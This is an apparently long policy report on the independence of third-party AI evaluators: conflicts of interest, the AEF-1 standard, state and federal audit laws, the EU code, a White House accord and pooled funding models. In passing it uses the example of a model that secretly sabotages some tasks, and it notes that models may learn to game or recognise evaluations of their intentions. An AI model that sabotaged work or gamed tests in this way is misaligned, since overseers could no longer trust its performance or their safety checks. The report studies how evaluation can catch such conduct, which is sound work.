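An evaluator with time for only 500 attempts might see no sabotage from the model in the earlier example, which sabotages one task in 1,000, and report that the model looks safe. The evaluator would not have lied, but would have drawn a firm conclusion from too little evidence.

If an INGO did poor work, a donor, the people it serves or a certifier might catch it. An AI evaluator also has funders, a public that relies on it and some professional standards. Unlike most aid organisations, it has rivals who could repeat its tests.

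### Developers and donors

A developer that pays for a test is in the best position to spot the mistake, because it has the model and probably its own results from similar tests. Its engineers would see at once that 500 attempts were too few. The developer can also end the contract. An INGO's donor has the same power but rarely knows as much about the work being assessed.

A donor who pays for wells at least wants them to work, but a developer that pays for an evaluation has little reason to complain about a mistake that makes its model look safer. It would object much faster if the evaluator wrongly accused the model of sabotage, so it is a good check on false alarms but a poor one on false reassurance. If the evaluator missed real sabotage, the developer may well want to know, since an accident could be expensive, but it can fix the model quietly without asking anyone to correct the public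 report.

Philanthropic donors usually have no such reason to prefer a reassuring report, but they know much less than a developer does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's donors presumably read the same redacted version as everyone else. Like DFID over Haiti, they rely on a document written by the organisation they fund, but in their case Anthropic has also removed some of it.

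A donor can still ask how many attempts the evaluator made and who chose the tests. It could also pay another expert to review a sample of the evaluator's reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar check on a larger scale: philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies would pay for public assessments of how good audits and auditors are.

Donors to AI evaluators, like INGO donors, may also reward what is easy to count, such as the number of invitations an evaluator gets from developers. If donors treat access to four companies as a sign of success, the evaluator has one more reason not to upset any of them.

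### One movement's money and friends

Many AI evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its supporters think advanced AI could threaten human survival, and they funded research on the subject long before most governments took an interest.

Bak-Coleman examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that wants to raise the standard of independent evaluation. He argues that all but a few belong to a group of organisations that grew up on the movement's money. Their staff and board members also overlap. A board member and former chief operating officer of METR was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI and for a charity linked to the movement. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity with oil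 money funded the supposedly independent groups that assessed BP and Shell.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to join METR.

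METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to testing its models. Bak-Coleman also expects to hear that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than intentions, and that even an honest evaluator can't do its job if the public doesn't trust it.

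METR's reply about the dates deals with the most obvious charge, that someone investigated a company while married to a member of its foundation's board. Readers would also want to know when talks about the seat began. The point about expertise is fair, but it is a better argument for hiring people from developers than for letting them assess a company they have just left.

Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that these people and organisations are connected, but it does not show that any of their reports are biased. He also calls the idea that AI may soon destroy humanity a "crank" claim, so he disagrees with many evaluators about why their work matters as well as who should pay for it.

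The criticisms also imply opposite biases, since friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator too lenient, while donors who fear AI might make it too alarmist. I worry more that evaluators with similar donors and views might all overlook the same problems. If most of them study whether models could escape human control, few may check whether a model gives bad advice to people claiming disability benefits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The Center itself belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, so the Forum's members don't all think alike.

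Wenar's "code of silence" among aid agencies is a version of the same problem, but INGOs have many more donors to turn to. An AI evaluator that fell out with both the developers and the movement's donors might struggle to find anyone else to pay for its work.

### Could the public spot a bad evaluation?

A person who gives the model ten tasks a day would encounter the first act of sabotage after about 100 days, on average, and would probably take it for an ordinary bug. Even someone who recognised it could not conclude that the evaluator had done a bad job, because a careful evaluator can miss a rare event. A villager with a broken pump has much better evidence that something went wrong than a user of the model does.

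Businesses that build the model into their own products are better placed to hold evaluators to account. One that runs 100,000 tasks a month would see about 100 cases of sabotage, if it could recognise them. It can also switch to another developer, like a customer in Brown and Moore's ordinary market. But it would naturally complain to the model's developer, which may not want to tell the evaluator that the reassuring report was wrong. Complaints about aid workers fail in a similar way when they reach only the person at fault.

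People who never use the model can't even do this. If a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, the patients may never learn which model was involved, let alone who tested it.

Some journalists and academics examine evaluations on the public's behalf. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe developers' models risk losing access to them or receiving legal threats. The paper also cites earlier findings that evaluators from the Global South are consistently underrepresented. The people checking the tests may therefore know little about how the models affect people in, say, rural Uganda.

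Expert readers also have trouble interpreting good results. Cotra notes that when a model does well on tests of its intentions, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game those tests.

Evaluators could make their mistakes easier to find. The evaluator in the example could have written, "We made 500 attempts. If the model sabotages one task in 1,000, we had a 61% chance of missing it." Readers could then judge the result without relying on the evaluator's opinion of its own work, much as they could with a ration painted on a warehouse wall. Eric Syphard, who runs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how much a model's responses vary. Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients, so Syphard was partly criticising competitors.

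Public criticism can change how an evaluator behaves once the facts are public, as it did at Epoch AI after the FrontierMath dispute. But critics could object only because Epoch had finally disclosed who paid for the benchmark.

### What AEF-1 requires

Professional standards could help the public by specifying what evaluators should disclose. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published its first standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist.

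Several clauses deal with independence. Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Under clause 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce wrote its own policy to meet this clause. The policy bars anyone from evaluating a developer's models if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. If a developer pays Transluce for an evaluation, both must disclose the payment.

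Clause 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest in each evaluation, including any shares that a rival of the developer owns in the evaluator. The checklist also includes a question on whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman thinks these clauses have large gaps. The word "simultaneously" leaves out someone who quit the developer last month, recently finished a consulting job there or is hoping for an offer. One person who worked on METR's report on four developers had recently left OpenAI, one of the four, and the checklist did not show this. Scientific journals usually ask about past competing interests too, and *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

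Clause 2.2 also does not forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. If Anthropic controlled an evaluator that assessed OpenAI, the evaluator would have to disclose any shares Anthropic held but would not break the clause. Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is too lax about family and friends, lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies private, and can't address an evaluator's hope that the developer will invite it back.

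Some of these gaps are easy to close. The checklist could cover the last four years instead of the present, and most people could answer it in a few minutes. A four-year ban on former employees would be much harder to adopt, because so few people know how to test frontier models. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a compromise on the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panellists with ties to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

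No checklist can remove an evaluator's hope that the developer will invite it back. An evaluator could disclose this hope, but every evaluator that wants more work would have to make the same disclosure, so it would not help readers distinguish between them.

### Who follows AEF-1, and who checks?

The forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Kalkar and colleagues list staff from all three among AEF-1's authors, so these organisations are following rules they helped to write. That is a good sign of sincerity but weak evidence that the rules are demanding, because they had more chance to shape AEF-1 around their existing habits than an evaluator whose staff had no part in it.

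Evaluators apparently complete the checklist themselves. Aid organisations can also assess themselves, but they need an audit by HQAI to get a certificate. AEF-1 does not seem to have an equivalent audit. If METR ticked the wrong box, it would be up to readers to notice, and they could do so only if METR had disclosed the facts elsewhere, as it did with the job talks.

Brundage and colleagues propose filling this gap with an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". They model the non-profit on the board that has overseen auditors of American companies since the Enron scandal. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

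Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain business if developers had to use accredited firms.

### The September letter

The heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, and on 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five conditions for them. More than 100 people signed it at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Buolamwini is better known for studying bias in today's systems than for warning about human extinction, so support for the conditions extends beyond the effective altruism movement. But signing the letter does not mean endorsing any particular evaluator.

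The table compares the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) with arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made that autumn.

| Subject | What the letter asks for | What companies arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Frontier developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it and don't make payment depend on the findings | Anthropic's first named evaluator, Accenture, is the largest user of Claude Code |
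| Range of views | Several evaluators with different expertise, free to say where they disagree with each other or with company staff | OpenAI named four assessors with different jobs |
| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, subject to quick and narrow redactions, and can speak directly to the board | Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's internal-only models, but can take them to a board committee |
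| Retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Anthropic funds Accenture directly |
| Access | The same systems, data and offices as senior staff who assess similar risks, and private conversations with relevant employees | METR's access at Anthropic comes close; OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to |

Accenture clearly has trouble meeting the first condition, because it has other significant business with Anthropic. The letter's condition is stricter than AEF-1's rule on control, since a developer can be an important customer or supplier of an evaluator without controlling it.

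The letter's condition on transparency lets companies redact material to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers probably falls under intellectual property, so a company could remove most of the best evidence from a report and still claim to meet the condition.

The condition on retaliation protects evaluators but does not mention the employees who help them. An engineer who heard about the dismissals at OpenAI might want a similar promise before speaking candidly to METR. The letter also doesn't explicitly stop a company from punishing an unflattering report by not inviting the evaluator back, which would be cheaper than a lawsuit and attract less attention.

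None of the five conditions gives users or other affected people a way to complain about an evaluation. The Core Humanitarian Standard does require aid agencies to have a complaints process, although many of them handle complaints badly.

The letter has no penalties, so it is mainly useful for judging what companies offer. A journalist or a parliamentary committee can check a company's offer against each condition and ask the company why it fell short.

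### Stricter rules and better measurement

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, goes further than AEF-1 on staff who change jobs. It proposes cooling-off periods for people moving from a developer to an auditor and from an auditor to a developer. The second would have prevented the case where someone assessed Anthropic while discussing a job there, or at least made the discussions pointless, because the person could not have started soon afterwards. That restriction would also make auditing a less attractive career, since developers tend to pay well.

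The paper says auditors should choose their own measures instead of just confirming the ones a company prefers. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but should not unduly influence its conclusions. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after the company updated the model.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels, so that readers would know how much an auditor had taken on trust. These range from relying heavily on what the company provides to being able to rule out serious deception by it. They regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend that the leading developers move to the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible. Similar labels would also help donors to INGOs, who could see that HQAI's auditors take less on trust than Accountable Now's panel.

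Employees of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI are among the paper's many authors, although the paper says not every author endorses all of it. Their organisations would probably get more work if developers had to be audited, but also more scrutiny.

Governments have concentrated more on how to measure AI models well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies that work on AI evaluation. It has ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya, the United States and the European Union. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI and says the network aims to build internationally recognised ways to evaluate it.

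UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises related advice from two other national institutes. Canada's institute advises evaluators to be clear about their aims and methods, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test. France's advises evaluators with limited time to work out first which decision their results should inform. Following that advice, the evaluator with 500 attempts might have realised that its results couldn't support a decision to release the model. Such guidance helps prevent carelessness, but it gives less protection against an evaluator that knows how to run a good test and fears the client's reaction.

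### Repeating the test

AI evaluators can repeat an assessment more closely than INGO evaluators can, because they can give the same task to the same model thousands of times. An INGO evaluator who visits a village a month after another evaluator may find a different pump broken and different people at home.

Suppose the first evaluator sees no sabotage in 500 attempts, and a rival sees it three times in 3,000. The rival's result would correct the first report's conclusion without discrediting its data or showing that the first evaluator was dishonest. Even if both teams ran identical tests, there would be a 63% chance that all three cases would fall among the rival's attempts, because it made six times as many.

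Now suppose both teams say they made 3,000 attempts, and the first reports no sabotage while the second reports 12 cases. If they had run the same test on the same model, each case would have been equally likely to turn up for either team, and the chance of all 12 going to the second would be 1 in 4,096. The teams almost certainly did something differently, and somebody should find out what it was.

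Evaluators might disagree without any of them being at fault. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Differences like these made Epoch AI's and OpenAI's scores for o3 hard to compare. A disagreement is informative only if evaluators publish the version, the settings and the number of attempts.

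The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, accepts in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that third parties can confirm a developer's results or add "methodological independence", which means approaching the same question by another method. Repeating a test is good at catching invented or careless results. A different method can also catch a test that was badly designed from the start, such as one that the model recognises as a test.

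Repeating an evaluation works best on models that anyone can buy access to. Before a model's release, a rival evaluator needs the developer's permission to test it. An embedded evaluation is even harder to repeat, because a second team would have to move into Anthropic's offices to check METR's conclusions about the company. Using several evaluators, as the letter recommends, would help provided that more than one of them studies the same question. OpenAI gave its four assessors mostly separate jobs, so they will cover more risks but check each other less.

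Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would make evaluations easier to check, because a second team can test a claim such as "we monitor all internal use of this model" more easily than a general judgement that risk is low.

Somebody has to pay to repeat an evaluator's test, and a donor may be less interested in funding a repeat than a new test. AI evaluation has nothing like Gujarat's paid re-checks, so evaluators repeat each other's work when it interests them or when they want to embarrass a rival. Agreement between evaluators is also weaker evidence if they use the same questions or share the same blind spots.

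Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A competitor would have the skills and equipment to repeat almost any test, and would not want to flatter the other company. But it would have a reason to exaggerate any faults, and few developers would want to show an unreleased model to the company most likely to copy it.

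## What do laws and agreements say about who audits AI developers?

AEF-1 is voluntary for evaluators, and no law requires developers to follow the September letter. Governments can make audits compulsory, as Gujarat did for its factories. In 2026 several American states passed laws on AI auditing, members of Congress introduced a bill, and the White House reached a voluntary agreement with six companies. The European Union (EU) published a code of practice in 2025.

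To compare these laws and agreements, it helps to ask whether a developer must have an audit, who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sees the findings, and who can discipline an auditor that does the job badly.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois has the strictest law so far. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers. Illinois went further by requiring an outside audit every year, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out. The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

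The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion) and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also hire a third party every year to check that it has met these obligations.

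The auditor checks whether the developer complied, not whether its models are safe. The developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, but the developer largely decides what to promise on each. If it promised a test of 500 attempts before each release and made them, the auditor would report that it complied, even though 500 attempts are too few to be much use in detecting the model that sabotages one task in 1,000. In Wenar's terms, the developer sets much of the standard, the auditor measures performance against it, and the state's attorney general penalises failure.

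Even if Cotra is right that it is too early to audit the risk itself, a compliance auditor can still find out whether a company ran the tests it promised to run.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the fee can't depend on the results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, for example, Goodfire could not audit Anthropic, though it could audit OpenAI. It is less clear whether a firm like Accenture could audit Anthropic, because the act doesn't define "financial interest" and Accenture is both a partner and a large customer of Anthropic.

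The act also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. Such a limit would not be enough by itself, since Gujarat had one and auditors there still filed many false reports.

The rules give the auditor better access than many evaluators have now. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against theft, but an auditor without notes or copies will find it hard to defend a disputed finding months later.

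Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency ordinarily get a redacted copy too. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

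A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For any company the rule covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so someone harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

The act sets no penalty for a careless or dishonest auditor. Its main safeguard is publicity. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest. An auditor that lied might still face a lawsuit under other laws.

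The protection for whistleblowers also has a gap, because it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor. It forbids developers from punishing employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. An engineer who tells the auditor that nobody watched the monitoring system one weekend may therefore have to rely on other laws for protection.

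It is also uncertain who will do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Accounting firms know the standards well but have few safety experts, while METR and Apollo Research probably have many safety experts but little experience with the standards. The two groups have until 2028 to hire from each other or work together.

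### California's SB 813 passed without its liability shield

The legislature's record shows that California's SB 813 passed and is now Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes. The Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contradicts this record, reporting that the bill failed in the 2026 session.

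LawAI's essay describes an older version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) also records. Under that version, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

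A certificate that shielded developers from lawsuits would have given them good reason to look for a lenient certifier. Removing the shield weakened that incentive, but it also gave developers less reason to hire any certifier at all.

The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, covers independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 2028 what an auditor needs to show to become an IVO. Audits remain voluntary for developers.

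A company that wants an IVO can choose one and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence, but it doesn't have to report what its audits found. The agency's role is therefore similar to that of HQAI's accreditor.

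California's rules for disciplining IVOs are much better than Illinois's. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, and these must cover conflicts of interest, poor records, misleading audit reports and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence or objectivity. The agency must also set up working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology best, but they have an interest in standards their employers can easily meet. The agency may consult consumer and labour groups, but it doesn't have to include them in the working groups.

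A companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) says that only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit" from then on. According to CalMatters, the public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor. None of the five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter gave the public a similar way to report misconduct.

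However, the register may leave out much of the work that evaluators do today. A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's studies of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models don't check compliance with a Californian statute, so METR probably would not have to register for them.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it thought California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both. That support put little burden on it, since neither law requires it to have an audit, but it also asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the two laws were a first step towards future requirements.

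### Connecticut's pilot and the bill in Congress

Connecticut is trying out IVOs. A law passed in May 2026 lets its consumer protection department approve up to five of them to assess AI systems against standards the state sets, as Kalkar and colleagues explain. Companies take part voluntarily. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit, but the result would not shield it completely.

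Connecticut therefore kept a weaker form of the incentive that California dropped. Suppose a patient sues a hospital over bad advice from its AI system. A certificate might persuade the court that the hospital had been careful, so the hospital has a reason to pay for one. It also has a reason to choose whichever of the five approved IVOs is most likely to grant one, even though the patient has to live with the consequences of the assessment.

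The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would go further than any state has. It would require the largest developers to have an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce assess them every six months. The IVOs would examine how developers manage catastrophic risks and report to federal overseers. CAISI, the government's evaluator, would develop frameworks and standards for the assessments. Developers would still typically choose and pay their IVOs, which LawAI considers a key flaw in laws of this kind.

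An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Immunity might encourage more firms to enter a risky new business. But DeFond and colleagues suggested that fear of lawsuits helped keep company auditors strict, and immunity would remove most of that fear for merely careless auditors.

The FRONTIER AI Act is still a bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. If a law like it passes, it could affect the audits in Illinois, because the Illinois act lets officials recognise federal rules that are at least roughly as strict and include third-party audits. A developer could then follow the federal rules instead.

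Other states are at an earlier stage. Kalkar and colleagues note that Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful there. A bill in Ohio would create a voluntary licence, which the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Revoking a licence over obsolete methods is unusual and probably wise, since a test that worked on last year's models may be of little use on this year's.

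### Europe's code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm, in addition to doing their own evaluations.

A developer can go without an outside evaluator if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception could realistically apply while so few people can do the work. A developer might be tempted to search half-heartedly, but if it finds no one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

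Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator, and the two settle payment between themselves. But the developer must explain its choice to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and pass on any evaluators' reports that confidentiality allows. Officials can then ask why a developer replaced a strict evaluator with a more lenient one. However, the AI Office supervises developers, and the code gives it no licence or register it could use to discipline evaluators.

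### The White House accord

Developers in Illinois don't need an auditor until 2028, but six companies have promised to hire one much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the main commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. An outside auditor or evaluator is supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, and an independent committee of its board oversees the findings and the company's response.

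*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

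| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public its plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

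The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is worth checking after the attack on Hugging Face.

The deadlines are short, but none is for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report two years later without missing a deadline. It may also hire the auditor a month before its own minimum standards exist, so the auditor could start without knowing what to measure the company against. An early start might still help if the auditor can tell the company that its draft standards are too vague to check.

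Desai objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a team to study its logs for three months or a firm to read its policies for a week. A firm could even assess controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells such assessments, but the objection is still good, because a developer looking for an easy audit could exploit any of these gaps.

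The argument for leaving the definition of an auditor open is that a strict one could exclude qualified evaluators. If the accord had accepted only accredited audit firms, METR might not have qualified, though it knows much more than most accountants about how models misbehave. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. The accord could have allowed both and still required auditors to disclose their business with the developer.

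Anthropic and OpenAI may argue that using their current outside evaluators meets the December deadline. Whether that is reasonable depends on the evaluator's terms, since an evaluator that studies one training run for a few weeks cannot judge all of a company's controls.

### Six answers to the five questions

The table compares the laws, the federal bill and the voluntary agreements.

| | Must there be an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the findings? | Who can discipline the auditor? |
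|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The public and state officials, with redactions | Nobody under the act |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The company that wants an audit | Usually that company | SB 813 creates no duty to publish them | A state agency, which can suspend an IVO |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | Usually the company | A court, if the company relies on them | The state decides which IVOs to approve |
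| FRONTIER AI Act (a bill) | Yes, every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Usually the developer | Federal overseers | The Department of Commerce, which controls the licences |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer | Left to the parties | The AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows | Nobody under the code |
| White House accord | Yes, but only as a promise | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | Only the developer |

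In all six laws and agreements, the developer or company chooses its own auditor, as companies did in Gujarat before the experiment. Several try to protect the auditor's independence by banning fees that depend on the result or by examining the auditor's conflicts of interest. These rules help, but a developer can still quietly replace a strict auditor the following year. Some proposals would take both the choice and the payment of auditors away from developers, but none of the six adopts one.

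The last column varies more, and it substantially affects an auditor's incentives. Suppose an auditor has five developers as clients and expects $3 million in future profit from each. One will leave unless it gets a lenient report. If getting caught would cost the auditor its licence, it would lose all $15 million, so leniency is profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 20%. If there is no licence to lose and only two clients would leave, perhaps because the other three like having a lenient auditor, it would lose $6 million, and the break-even chance rises to 50%.

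The threat of losing a licence deters bad audits only if somebody can discover them. Neither Illinois nor SB 813 provides for anyone to repeat a sample of an auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. California's agency can suspend an IVO for a misleading report, but it will have to learn from someone else that the report was misleading. A rival auditor would be a good source but may not be able to see the evidence.

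These laws also tend to focus on catastrophes. In Illinois, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that wrongly tells thousands of people they don't qualify for disability benefits would not count. Kalkar and colleagues argue that IVOs should serve the organisations that use AI and the people it affects, as well as the developers. They also say the same model may need an independent assessment when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

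Legislators have some reason to start with catastrophes, because they are hard to reverse and existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection already cover many everyday harms. But if someone loses benefits because of a model's mistake, an audit that didn't cover that kind of mistake does little to help them. In California from 2029, that person will be able to report a registered auditor for misconduct, but would first have to find out that an audit took place and what the auditor did wrong.

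## Would a different way of paying make AI evaluators independent?

Several proposals would change who chooses and pays AI evaluators. Some would copy parts of the Gujarat experiment, in which researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and re-checked their readings. Others would rely on insurers, taxes or donations.

Gujarat's auditors could measure the smoke from a factory's chimney without its managers' help, but AI evaluators cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates. A good proposal therefore has to settle who selects the evaluator, what the evaluator may see and who re-checks the work, as well as who pays.

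### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues have a detailed plan for a pooled fund. A law would make companies pay into it in advance, on a sliding scale that takes account of how much evaluation their systems need. A separate administrator would collect the money, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern the fund. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify as IVOs and inspect their work.

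One of their examples is an AI tutor that an education company builds for schools on a frontier developer's model. Suppose schools want to know how often the tutor teaches children a wrong maths method.

The administrator invites bids from IVOs that know about both AI and education. One offers to check 500 lessons for $100,000, and another offers to check 3,000 for $250,000. A committee rejects any bid whose plan is technically inadequate before it compares prices. If the mistakes are rare, 500 lessons may be too few to find them, so the committee should reject the cheaper bid. The education company can object to the winner over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.

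The evaluator then asks the education company for records of real lessons and the developer for information about the model. The oversight body checks that these requests are proportionate. If the developer objects, it can offer an alternative, and an independent arbitrator makes a binding decision. If information is still missing, the evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer can't earn a pass by withholding records.

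The administrator pays in stages, when the evaluator has collected its data, handed over its evidence and submitted its final assessment. The administrator checks that certified staff did the work and followed the plan, but it doesn't need to see the findings. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable report or for a long list of faults. The education company and the oversight body get the full report, and parents and teachers can read a public statement of the result and its limits.

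The fund also sets money aside for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block. The oversight body inspects some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes ones and any that attract credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lack support has to do more work at its own expense and can lose its IVO status if it keeps failing. These checks resemble the ones the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

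Under this plan the administrator would hand out assignments, so an evaluator could annoy a developer without losing business. The evaluator would want to please the administrator instead. That is a better incentive because the administrator gains nothing from a lenient report, though a busy administrator might come to prefer evaluators who cause few disputes.

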